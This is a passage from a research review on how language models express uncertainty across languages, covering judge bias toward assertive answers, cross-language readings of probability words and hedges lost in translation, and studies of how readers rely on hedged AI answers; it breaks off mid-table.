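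*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested for this with a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain. It has 320 short factual questions, each written in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each language, every question has a right and a wrong answer, each in an assertive and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also received the reference answer.

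In a pilot with 80 items, covering five questions in four language varieties, the judge accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik looked at the errors and found that some Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones in the full benchmark.

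The bias returned when the judge compared two answers side by side, although it could declare a tie.

| Answers compared | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Confident wording almost never outweighed a factual error in the judge's choices. When two answers were equally correct, the judge chose the more assertive one in at least 98.75% of cases in each of the four varieties. In training, this preference would push a model towards assertive answers in all four, which could help explain why confidence is high across languages but not why it differs between them.

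Short factual questions probably make the preference stronger, because the reference answer has no hedge and so is closer to the assertive version. Datta and Baitalik also tested only one judge with one prompt. An earlier benchmark, EMBER, showed that judges penalised epistemic markers, especially hedges, even when they scored answers one at a time. Since the multilingual version of that effect disappeared with better templates, researchers who find it in another language should first check that native speakers consider the hedged sentences natural.

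Automated judges can also score languages differently. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, gave automated judges and reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages and found that scores differed significantly between languages. If a reward model adds the same amount to every German score, its ranking of two German answers doesn't change. But the bias matters when a developer compares scores across languages, for example by keeping only training answers above a fixed score.

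### Claude's candour in 20 languages

Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with three versions of the company's model Claude. The conversations were split evenly among the 20 languages people use most with Claude. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as accuracy or encouragement, its replies expressed. Anthropic then combined values that tended to occur together into four scales, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

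One scale runs from candour, which includes openness about uncertainty, to execution, which means giving a polished and confident answer. Replies in Dutch leaned most towards candour, and English replies also leaned that way. Replies in Indonesian leaned most towards execution, as did Arabic replies to a lesser degree. This was one of the two scales on which languages differed most.

The scale is only an indirect measure of hedging. It also covers honesty and transparency, and the behaviour Anthropic describes as typical of Claude in Dutch is admitting its own errors. All the conversations involved subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a job, so the results can't show whether Claude expressed more doubt where it was more likely to be wrong. Because Claude did the labelling, some of the differences may come from how it judges text in each language.

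## What likelihood readers attach to uncertainty words in different languages

Readers could misunderstand a model's hedges even if the model chose them perfectly. Two people who read "it's probably Canberra" may differ considerably on how likely the answer is to be right. According to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person interprets such words fairly consistently, but interpretations vary widely between people. One person might always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%.

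### Measuring the meaning of a word

The simplest method is to ask readers for one number per word and take the average, but the average can hide disagreement. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of English probability words, and "possible" averaged about 37%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) note in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that readers had split into one group near 0% and another near 50%, so the average describes few of them. Researchers also have to measure each word separately, even opposites, because the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%.

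Asking for a range gives more information. In Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, readers gave a lowest estimate *L*, a best estimate *B* and a highest estimate *U* for each phrase. The researchers turned these into a membership function, which scores how well any probability *p* fits the phrase:

$$m(p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-L}{B-L} & \text{if } L \le p \le B \\[2ex] \dfrac{U-p}{U-B} & \text{if } B < p \le U \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

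If a reader gives 50% as the lowest probability "likely" can mean, 70% as the best fit and 80% as the highest, then 70% scores 1, 60% and 75% score 0.5, and 40% scores 0. Averaging these scores over many readers for each phrase shows the probability at which the next phrase becomes a better fit.

The likelihood people attach to a phrase also depends on whether they are asked to turn the phrase into a number or to choose a phrase for a number. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, studied 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants saw a phrase describing their chance of winning a prize and coloured squares in a 10 × 10 grid to match it. They also chose a phrase for a grid that was already coloured. They typically coloured very few squares for "almost no chance", but accepted the same phrase for grids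 with more. Studies that only ask people to turn words into numbers may therefore make the words look more extreme than they are in use.

The likelihood readers attach to a word can also depend on context. *Lost in Translation?*, which compares readers in China and the UK, cites evidence that English speakers take the same word to mean a higher probability when the possible outcome is very bad.

*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found enormous differences in how readers interpreted the same phrases, even within a homogeneous sample, and concluded that a table converting Dutch phrases into numbers was not feasible. Regular practice in estimating probabilities did not seem to make people agree more.

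### Climate reports in 17 languages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. In 2014 Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published a survey of how the public in 24 countries understands these words. The survey had 25 samples and 17 languages and produced almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*).

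Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of four phrases, and gave a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for the probability the sentence was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences as published and could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other group saw the IPCC's numerical range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table shows how often the estimates fell within the IPCC's range. The last column gives the ranges that Ho and colleagues derived from how American participants in the same survey understood the phrases without context.

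| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Match, words in the sentence | Match, words and range in the sentence | Range based on American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% | 15–40% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% | 75–100% |

On average, 27% of readers' estimates matched the IPCC's meaning when the sentence contained only words, and 40% when it also contained the numerical range. In every sample, readers took the phrases to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

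How far estimates fell outside the IPCC ranges is better evidence of this pull towards 50% than the match rates. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants put a "very likely" sentence at around 70%, some 20 points below the bottom of the range. The match rates alone could not have shown the pull, because all four ranges end at 0% or 100%, so any estimate that misses a range must fall on the side nearer 50%.

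Part of that gap may come from the subject. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, reports an average of 84% for "very likely". Readers who doubt that heat waves will become more frequent may give a low number even though the question is about what the authors meant. Budescu gave this explanation when Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the survey for the news site SciDev.Net, asked why only 40% of estimates matched the range even when readers could see it.

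Experts don't follow the definitions reliably either. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that the ranges they gave for "likely" and "very unlikely" only partly agreed with IPCC guidance. The respondents also gave wider ranges when they saw the phrases in report sentences than alone.

Adding numbers helped in every country. It raised the match rate, narrowed the ranges readers gave, and made their interpretations more similar across languages. The method also works outside climate science. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on phrases that US intelligence agencies define numerically. Agreement with the definitions was 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the phrase and 32% when readers had no numbers.

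### Differences between countries and between individuals

Budescu describes the main patterns as remarkably stable across samples and languages, but gives no figure for how much countries differed compared with individuals. Other results suggest that individual differences are large. Ho and colleagues tested their American ranges on British and Australian participants reading the IPCC sentences, and the ranges captured 43% of estimates. The IPCC's own ranges captured 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia. (The confidence interval printed for Australia runs from 29% to 38%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.) Part of the improvement over the IPCC's ranges comes from the American ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" being wider. Even so, ranges based on ordinary American usage missed more than half the estimates of other English speakers.

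Ho and colleagues also asked Canadian and British intelligence analysts how well different probabilities fitted each phrase. For "unlikely", the best-fitting value averaged 36.5% among the Canadians and 28.3% among the British. The standard deviations within the two groups were 28 and 22 points, so analysts from the same country differed far more than the two averages did. With only 31 Canadians and 24 Britons answering, the 8-point gap between the averages could easily be due to chance.

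The average likelihood that readers attach to a word and its translations can differ by more than the typical spread among speakers of one language. In Rakotondravony and colleagues' study, the grids that people coloured averaged 20 points lower for the French version of "likely" than for the English word, and 26 points lower for the German version. The reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 16 points among speakers of the same language. But the translators used *possible* in French and *möglich* in German, which both normally mean "possible". The gaps may therefore come from the weaker words rather than from greater caution among French and German readers.

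Five of the 18 phrases, including "almost certain" and "chances about even", did not differ significantly in meaning among the five languages. Mandarin differed from English most often, on seven phrases, but its translators also agreed least. For eight phrases, the three Mandarin translators each suggested a different translation. Readers of the Mandarin version of "implausible" split into two groups, and the middle half of their answers covered 91 points of the scale.

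### Phrases written by a model in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues measured how people understand the kind of sentences a model produces. They had GPT-5 mini rephrase correct answers to exam questions at different levels of confidence, separately in each language. They then selected 20 questions per language, with one phrase at each of four confidence levels (lowest, low, moderate and high), for a total of 560 phrases.

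Ten native speakers per language saw each question with the model's reply. They used two sliders to give the lowest and highest chance the model seemed to assign to its answer, and were told to ignore whether the answer was right. The table shows the average slider positions. The last column gives the number of phrases for which the speakers' ranges fell into two groups with a gap between them.

| Language | Annotators kept | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance | Split phrases (of 80) |
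|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47.2% | 68.8% | 11 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3% | 65.6% | 1 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0% | 68.0% | 10 |
| English | 10 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 11 |
| French | 10 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 4 |
| German | 10 | 36.5% | 60.8% | 3 |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3% | 59.9% | 20 |

In many of the splits, only one annotator disagreed with the rest. In Japanese, though, eight of the 20 split phrases had at least two annotators on each side, compared with three of 11 in English. The eight Japanese phrases included the double hedge from the earlier Canberra example, and the three English ones included "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct".

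### Fitting a curve to the ranges

The curve that Terranova and colleagues fitted to each phrase's ranges is a Beta distribution. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When they are equal the curve is symmetrical around 0.5, and when both are larger it is narrower. If annotator *i* gives a range from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, the share of the curve inside that range is

$$p_i = F(u_i) - F(l_i)$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. The fitting program looks for the α and β that make the sum of ln *p*ᵢ over all the annotators as high as possible.

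Suppose, for illustration, that three people read "I guess it's C" and give ranges of 10–40%, 30–70% and 60–90%. These are the results for three possible curves:

| Curve | Share in 10–40% | Share in 30–70% | Share in 60–90% | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.324 | 0.568 | 0.324 | −2.82 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.309 | 0.674 | 0.309 | −2.74 |
| Beta(4, 4) | 0.287 | 0.748 | 0.287 | −2.79 |

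Beta(3, 3) has the highest sum and is very close to the best possible fit. Its average is 50% and its standard deviation is about 19 percentage points. The curve reflects the readers' disagreement better than a single number would, but it peaks at 50%, which is outside two of the three readers' ranges. When readers are divided over a phrase, a curve with a single peak can be highest at a value few of them would choose.

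The formula also works poorly when readers agree. If all three had answered 30–70%, a thin spike at either 40% or 50% would fit almost perfectly, because nearly all of it would lie inside every range. Terranova and colleagues start the search from a curve based on the midpoints and widths of the ranges, which may keep the results sensible, but nothing in the published formula favors a curve as wide as the ranges. The fitted spread therefore shows how much readers disagree better than it shows how vague each reader finds the phrase.

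### How the languages differed

The ratings differed significantly between languages at all four levels of confidence. The differences were largest for the lowest and high levels and smallest for the moderate level, where only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly. Terranova and colleagues conclude that Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases of low certainty and Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases of high certainty. They say this confirms cultural and linguistic differences.

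The Japanese result is clear in the data, since speakers of all six other languages gave higher values to high-certainty phrases than Japanese speakers did. Unless the paper's table of comparisons contains a misprint, the finding that Italian and Hindi speakers give higher values to doubtful phrases holds only for the lowest level, such as a reply that expresses almost no confidence. At the next level up, the table shows English and German speakers giving higher values than Italian and Hindi speakers, who gave higher values than Japanese and Chinese speakers.

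### Do these differences come from culture?

GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so no two groups of annotators judged the same phrases. If the model's "high certainty" sentences are milder in Japanese than in German, Japanese readers would give them lower values even if both groups interpreted certainty the same way. This is plausible because GPT-4o chose weaker markers in Japanese in Rathi and colleagues' tests.

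The quality checks could easily have missed such a difference. Terranova and colleagues checked samples by hand only in English and Italian, and translated the answers in the other languages back into English. In a second round of editing, a language model followed different instructions for each language, such as to make Japanese refusals to answer less cold.

Translating one set of phrases into every language would not fully solve the problem, as *möglich* shows. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses GPT-5 mini's confident Japanese phrases should expect readers to take them as less confident than the German ones.

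Small samples are another problem. The same seven to ten people judged every phrase in a language, so a few who tended to put their sliders high would raise the scores for the whole language. If the annotators' personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure), the gap between two groups of ten has a standard error of 10 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 4.5 points. Chance alone could then explain why the midpoint of the average Italian range is 8 points higher than the English one.

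The very small p-values don't remove this worry, because the reported p-values and effect sizes are roughly what a test would give if it compared 20 phrase averages per language at each level. Such a test can show that the same annotators would probably respond similarly to 20 more phrases from the same model, but not that ten other Italians would respond like these ten.

Attitudes to AI could also have affected the ratings, since the sliders measured how sure a model seemed. Terranova and colleagues asked about these attitudes in every language except English, so they cannot use the answers to explain why English differs from the other languages.

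The attention checks may have hidden real differences between languages. Terranova and colleagues excluded annotators who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40%, or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. These rules catch people who move the sliders at random, but they also remove anyone who sincerely reads a high-certainty phrase as weak or a low-certainty phrase as fairly strong. The checks removed three of the ten Hindi annotators, two of the ten Chinese and one of the ten Japanese, but none in the four European languages. If some of the three Hindi annotators were excluded for giving high values to low-certainty phrases, the study understates the difference it reports for Hindi.

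## Whether expressed uncertainty survives translation

Translation can distort a hedge in three ways. The target language may have no single word that matches the original hedge. It may have an accepted equivalent that readers take to mean a higher or lower chance than the original does. Or the translator may omit the hedge or write something stronger, even though a good equivalent exists.

Translation can lose a distinction when the target language uses one word for both meanings. The German verb *können*, for example, covers both ability and possibility, which *Lost in Machine Translation* (Cohn-Gordon and Goodman, 2019) associates with English "could" and "might". A translation program turned both "prospects for this year could be better" and "prospects for this year might be better" into the same German sentence. German speakers can still express the difference, for instance by adding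 *vielleicht* ("perhaps"). English speakers also often use "could" to mean "might", so little meaning may be lost in this case.

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and translates it into Chinese as *kěnéng*. In two studies, however, the typical Chinese reader took *kěnéng* to mean a probability of 50%.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) illustrates a strengthened hedge with a German sentence in which a new rule could end a certain freedom. In the deliberately wrong English translation, the freedom "will end".

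### Climate phrases in China and Britain

The evidence on *kěnéng* comes from *Lost in Translation?*, in which Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) tested the IPCC's seven probability phrases in English and Chinese. Participants saw each phrase alone, without the IPCC's definitions, and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that an expert would mean by it when describing a future event. The first study compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Shandong province. The second compared 80 people in Hyde Park, London, with 105 in a park in Jinan, the capital of Shandong.

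The largest differences were at the high end of the scale. The table gives the median answers of the Chinese participants.

| IPCC phrase | Chinese version | IPCC meaning | Median, students | Median, park visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | Above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | Above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | *kěnéng* | Above 66% | 50% | 50% |

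British answers were also closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but less so than Chinese answers. For the phrases other than "about as likely as not", the students' answers were on average 32 points from 50% in London and 20 points in Shandong. In the parks, the averages were 24 points for British participants and 19 for Chinese participants. Chinese participants also distinguished less between the phrases. Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven in the IPCC's order, compared with 37% of the British students.

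The Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. The error seems to come from translating piece by piece, since *kěnéng* stood for "likely" and *bù* means "not". It also put the scale out of order, because "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) became *jīhū bù kěnéng*, or "almost impossible", which implies a higher probability than the "impossible" used for "unlikely" (below 33%). Harris and colleagues used a better translation, *bù dà kěnéng*, for their main comparisons.

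Readers also misread phrases that had not been translated. In Hyde Park, one participant thinking aloud wanted to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. British park visitors' answers for the low-probability phrases varied more than the Chinese answers.

As Harris and colleagues acknowledge, the two studies can't show whether the Chinese participants tended to interpret probability words differently or just read weaker ones. *Kěnéng* is often closer to "possible" than to "likely". In earlier research that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. A stronger word might have removed much of the difference between the groups. But in the same research, Chinese speakers produced fewer probability phrases than English speakers, so a translator would have fewer to choose from.

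### Separating the translation from the reader

Accountants have a practical reason to care about these differences. International standards use terms such as "probable" and "remote", and companies in different countries are supposed to apply them alike. Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, a working paper that they published as an article in 2003, used three groups to find out where differences come from:

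- American accountants rated English expressions from the standards.
- German-speaking accountants rated the German translations (109 people).
- Other German-speaking accountants rated the English expressions (62 people).

Each participant gave a single probability for each expression. If Americans and German speakers give different probabilities for the same English word, translation can't be the direct cause. Translation has changed the meaning when German speakers give different probabilities for an English term and its German version.

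Americans and German speakers gave significantly different averages for nine of the 16 English expressions. The German speakers' averages were lower for seven of these and higher for "assurance" and "remote". The American average for "remote" was 16%. Americans also disagreed with each other, and the standard deviation of their answers ranged from about 10 to 24 points, depending on the expression.

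When the German speakers read German instead, Doupnik and Richter found significant differences from the Americans for eight pairs of expressions. Whether the readings differed could depend on the translator's choice of words. Of the three German versions of "no longer probable" they tested, *nicht mehr erwartet* and *nicht mehr wahrscheinlich* differed significantly from the English, but *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* did not.

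The difference for "assurance" is harder to explain by the translation's choice of word. German speakers gave the German translation, *Gewissheit* ("certainty"), a much higher probability than Americans gave "assurance". But German speakers reading English also gave "assurance" a higher probability than the Americans did, and a higher one than they gave any other expression.

Doupnik and Richter conclude that culture affected more expressions than translation did, and that standards may have to avoid vague terms altogether. But their comparison probably overstates the role of culture. The German speakers were reading a foreign language, and some may have mentally translated "assurance" as *Gewissheit*, which the comparison would count as a cultural difference. Fewer of the German accountants replied to the English questionnaires, so those who did may also have been unusual.

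German, Austrian and Swiss accountants gave nearly the same values to the German terms. At least among accountants, language mattered more than country, although only eight Austrians took part.

The same problem arises within one country. In 1994, Davidson and Chrisman published a study of how uncertainty expressions were translated in Canada's accounting and auditing standards. Harris and colleagues cite it together with Doupnik and Richter's work as evidence that both translation and culture cause differences.

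Translators may also change hedges on purpose to suit local taste. Kranich's 2011 study of popular science compares English texts, their German translations and texts originally written in German. If the translations hedge more like the German originals than the English ones, the translators have adapted the text. Evidence that German speakers use more boosters is limited, but if they do, a translator aiming for natural German would have a reason to make doubtful sentences firmer. This need not mislead readers, because if Germans expect fewer hedges, one hedge in German may express as much doubt as two in English.

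### Early work on machine translation

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman collected 500 pairs of different English sentences that a program had translated into the same German sentence, to see which distinctions machine translation loses. The lost distinction was one of modality, such as "could" and "might", in 16 pairs and one of tense in 54. Since they selected only pairs with identical translations, these figures don't measure how often hedges disappear when ordinary text is translated.

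Their remedy was to favour translations from which a second program could recover the original sentence. For an English sentence *w*, the score of a possible German translation *u* is

$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto S_0(u \mid w)\, L_0(w \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

*S*₀ is the probability that the ordinary translation program gives to *u*. *L*₀ is the probability that a German-to-English program translates *u* back into the original sentence. The weight α sets how much *L*₀ counts.

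Suppose the English sentence is "Prospects might be better", and the program gives a probability of 0.6 to a translation with *könnten* and 0.3 to one with *vielleicht*. Suppose also that the reverse program recovers "might" with a probability of 0.2 from the first and 0.7 from the second. With α = 1, the scores are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the translation with *vielleicht* is chosen. With α = 0.1, the value that Cohn-Gordon and Goodman used, the scores are about 0.51 and 0.29, so the one with the ambiguous *könnten* is chosen. At that setting, recoverability changes the choice only when the translation probabilities are close.

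There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the system compared two candidates for each next word, completed the sentence with each, and checked which completion made the original easier to recover. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman tested it on 750 news sentences using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. When Google Translate translated the German back into English, overlap with the original rose from 43.4 to 47.3. The BLEU score of the German itself also rose slightly, from 37.4 to 38.3. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman did not score hedges separately.

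Translating a hedge back into English, a common check on translations, can fail to show that readers will misunderstand it. If one program always translates "likely" as *kěnéng* and another always translates *kěnéng* as "likely", the original word is recovered, but a Chinese reader may still take the answer to have an even chance of being right.

The 2022 ACES test set is for testing the programs that grade translations, which developers use to choose between translation systems. It has 36,476 examples, covering 68 kinds of problem and 146 language pairs. To test modality, Amrhein and colleagues translated German sentences containing a modal verb into English with Google Translate, correcting the modal by hand where necessary. They then made a bad version of each translation by deleting the modal or replacing it with one of a different meaning or strength. A grading program passes if it gives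 the good version the higher score.

A program that only counts words shared with the reference translation would not pass this test. In the example about the rule that could end a freedom, the reference contains "might", the good version "could" and the bad version "will". The two versions are otherwise identical, and neither "could" nor "will" matches the reference, so the program would score them equally.

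The modality test detects large errors better than small ones. Amrhein and colleagues examined only a few English modal verbs and treated "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent. A system could pass every example and still translate "probably" with a word that readers take to mean an 85% chance.

### How language models interpret probability words

Language models now do much of the translation, but few studies appear to have directly tested how they translate hedges. A limited search for such tests from 2025 and 2026 found none. The comparisons of translated questions described earlier measured whether models still answered correctly, not whether their hedges stayed equally strong.

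The closest evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), which measured the probabilities that models assign to 17 English expressions of probability and their Chinese translations. The researchers put each expression into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked the models how probable the event was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in both languages, and ERNIE-4, a Baidu model trained mostly on Chinese text, answered in Chinese. The human figures used for comparison came from an earlier survey of 123 people on the English expressions.

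In English, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the survey on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, but its median for "almost certain" was the same as the human one. The next table shows some of the larger gaps between English and Chinese in the 2024 preprint.

| Expression | Gap between medians, GPT-3.5 | Gap between medians, GPT-4 |
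|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 10 points | 10 points |
| Very good chance | 15 points | 10 points |
| We doubt | 65 points | 40 points |

Tang and colleagues call the differences between the two languages minor in some parts of their paper and significant in another. Both descriptions can be fair if most expressions differed little and a few differed a lot.

A gap of 65 points means that GPT-3.5 assigned "we doubt" a probability of at least 65% in one of the languages. The translation may be responsible, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is fairly likely. ERNIE-4's median for the Chinese version was also 40 points from the human median for the English one, so poor knowledge of Chinese is an unlikely explanation.

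The translations may have affected other results too. The sample prompt in Tang and colleagues' paper gives *kěnéng* as the expression being tested, but its sentence contains *hěn kěnéng*, the IPCC's translation of "very likely". This may only be a slip in the example, but such a mismatch can turn a comparison of languages into a comparison of stronger and weaker words.

The study also has no ratings by Chinese speakers, so ERNIE-4 might agree with Chinese readers even where it disagrees with the survey. Because the prompt asked for the model's own opinion, the answers could reflect its beliefs about the events as well as the meaning of the words. Petridis and colleagues cite research which found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the accompanying statement, an effect that was much smaller in people.

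Petridis and colleagues avoided that problem in August 2026 by giving 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, probability words outside sentences. The models ranked 11 English words in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities. For "possible", the models averaged about 51%, compared with the human average of 37% given earlier.

They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. For most models, the second number was reasonably close to the first, but a few models did no better than chance. A researcher could test translation in a similar way by asking a model for the probability that an English phrase implies and for a Chinese translation of the phrase, then asking Chinese speakers what probability the translation implies.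 Any difference between the two probabilities would show how far the strength of the claim had shifted.

Such a test still wouldn't show whether the original phrase was accurate. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that the confidence implied by models' uncertainty phrases often differs from the confidence people read into them. They compared the models with a table of human values averaged from several studies. For "likely", one study had found a value of 0.72 and another 0.70. They then fitted a separate table to each model, based on how often its answers were right. Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right only 55% of the time. If a translator chooses a Chinese phrase that readers take to mean 70%, the translation is faithful, but Chinese readers will still be given too much confidence in the model's answers.

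### When 70% becomes 85%

Suppose a model writes "It's probably..." in 100 English answers, of which 70 are right. English readers take "probably" to mean 70%, so the wording is perfectly calibrated. The system then translates the answers, and readers take the translated hedge to mean 85%. The same 70 answers are right, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.23.

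Now suppose the model also writes "It's possibly..." in another 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and that English readers take "possibly" to mean 40%. The three kinds of translation failure affect the scores for the 200 answers differently. (All the figures are invented.)

| Version | "Probably" read as | "Possibly" read as | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0.65 |
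| One word for both hedges | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stronger word for "probably" | 85% | 40% | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Both hedges dropped | 95% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The stronger word makes readers too confident, but they can still tell which answers are more likely to be right. A researcher could correct the error by measuring how people read the word and choosing a milder one. When the hedges are merged, calibration looks perfect because exactly 55% of the 200 answers are right, but readers can no longer distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. Dropping the hedges causes both problems. A test of translated hedges therefore has to measure discrimination as well as calibration.

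A model can avoid the problem by writing its answer directly in the reader's language, but this may not remove the influence of English hedges. Terranova and colleagues share the earlier worry that English habits carry over into models' other languages.

Another option is to put a number beside the hedge, as in "probably (about 70%)". Harris and colleagues recommend this for climate reports because numbers don't need translating, and it helped in the 24-country study. The number would have to come from measurements of how often such answers are right, since the percentages that models write themselves are often badly calibrated even before translation.

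## When readers rely on the answer

A reader who takes "probably" to mean a 70% chance still has to decide whether 70% is good enough. It may do for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. Suppose that a wrong answer would cost the reader *L*, that looking the answer up costs *c* and always settles the matter, and that the reader thinks the answer has a probability *p* of being right. Relying on it is worthwhile if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking:

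$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a mistake would be ten times as bad for a reader as having to check the answer, the threshold for relying on it unchecked is a 90% probability that it is correct. A hedge changes what the reader does only if it moves this probability, *p*, across the threshold. Two readers who understand a phrase identically can therefore act differently if their thresholds differ.

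### Hedged answers in English

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect reliance among 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the questions correctly. In two of these groups, half the replies opened with a hedge, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") for one group and in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...") for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged replies were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

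| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference between groups. They helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In that group, participants gave the right answer 52.0% of the time after a hedged wrong reply and 43.6% after an unhedged one. When the AI was right, their accuracy was slightly lower after a hedge (89.2% against 92.2%). But misplaced reliance remained common, since participants still answered wrongly after nearly half of the hedged wrong replies.

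The difference between personal and impersonal hedges could matter in Japanese, where academic writers often use forms such as *kangaerareru* that leave out who is thinking. However, the evidence on which kind affects readers more is mixed. Participants who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of unhedged replies and 70.9% of hedged ones. The drop was smaller among those who saw first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, but these hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged replies. Only first-person hedges reduced participants' stated wish to use the system.

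Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why the AI used them. Most (102) thought it had trouble answering the particular question. A few suggested it was avoiding blame or trying to seem more human. Readers who are used to polite hedging might favour these social explanations, which give them less reason to check the answer, but the experiment included only Americans.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people thought an answer was more likely to be right when the model said "I am somewhat sure" than when it said "I am not sure", and more likely still when it said "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases,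 while the model had been right in 39%. Selecting the replies whose wording matched the model's confidence did not improve participants' answers. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one, so a hedge may be of little use to someone who can't check the answer.

Signs of uncertainty don't always reduce people's confidence in an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), confidence was lowest among people who saw no information about uncertainty, at 3.24 on a five-point scale. It was highest, at 3.52, among those who saw a display that, according to the study, made the AI's reasoning more transparent.

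### The same readers in two languages

Rathi and colleagues adapted their reliance test from *REL-A.I.*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues. They used 60 questions from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which were among the hardest geography questions on an online quiz site, so that participants would rarely know the answer. The participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* all lived in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues warned that their results gave a narrow, US-centred view of how people interpret such wording.

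The 45 bilinguals in each language pair judged all 30 replies in one language, then the 30 in the other, with the language order randomized. For each reply, they chose between "Use the AI's response" and "I'll look it up myself later". The replies in each language used five hedges, 15 moderate markers and five boosters from GPT-4o's output, plus five plain openings such as "The answer is...".

The next table shows how often participants relied on boosters and how often GPT-4o's boosted answers to exam questions were wrong. The last column is the product of the two rates.

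| Language | Reliance on boosters | Overconfidence rate | Product |
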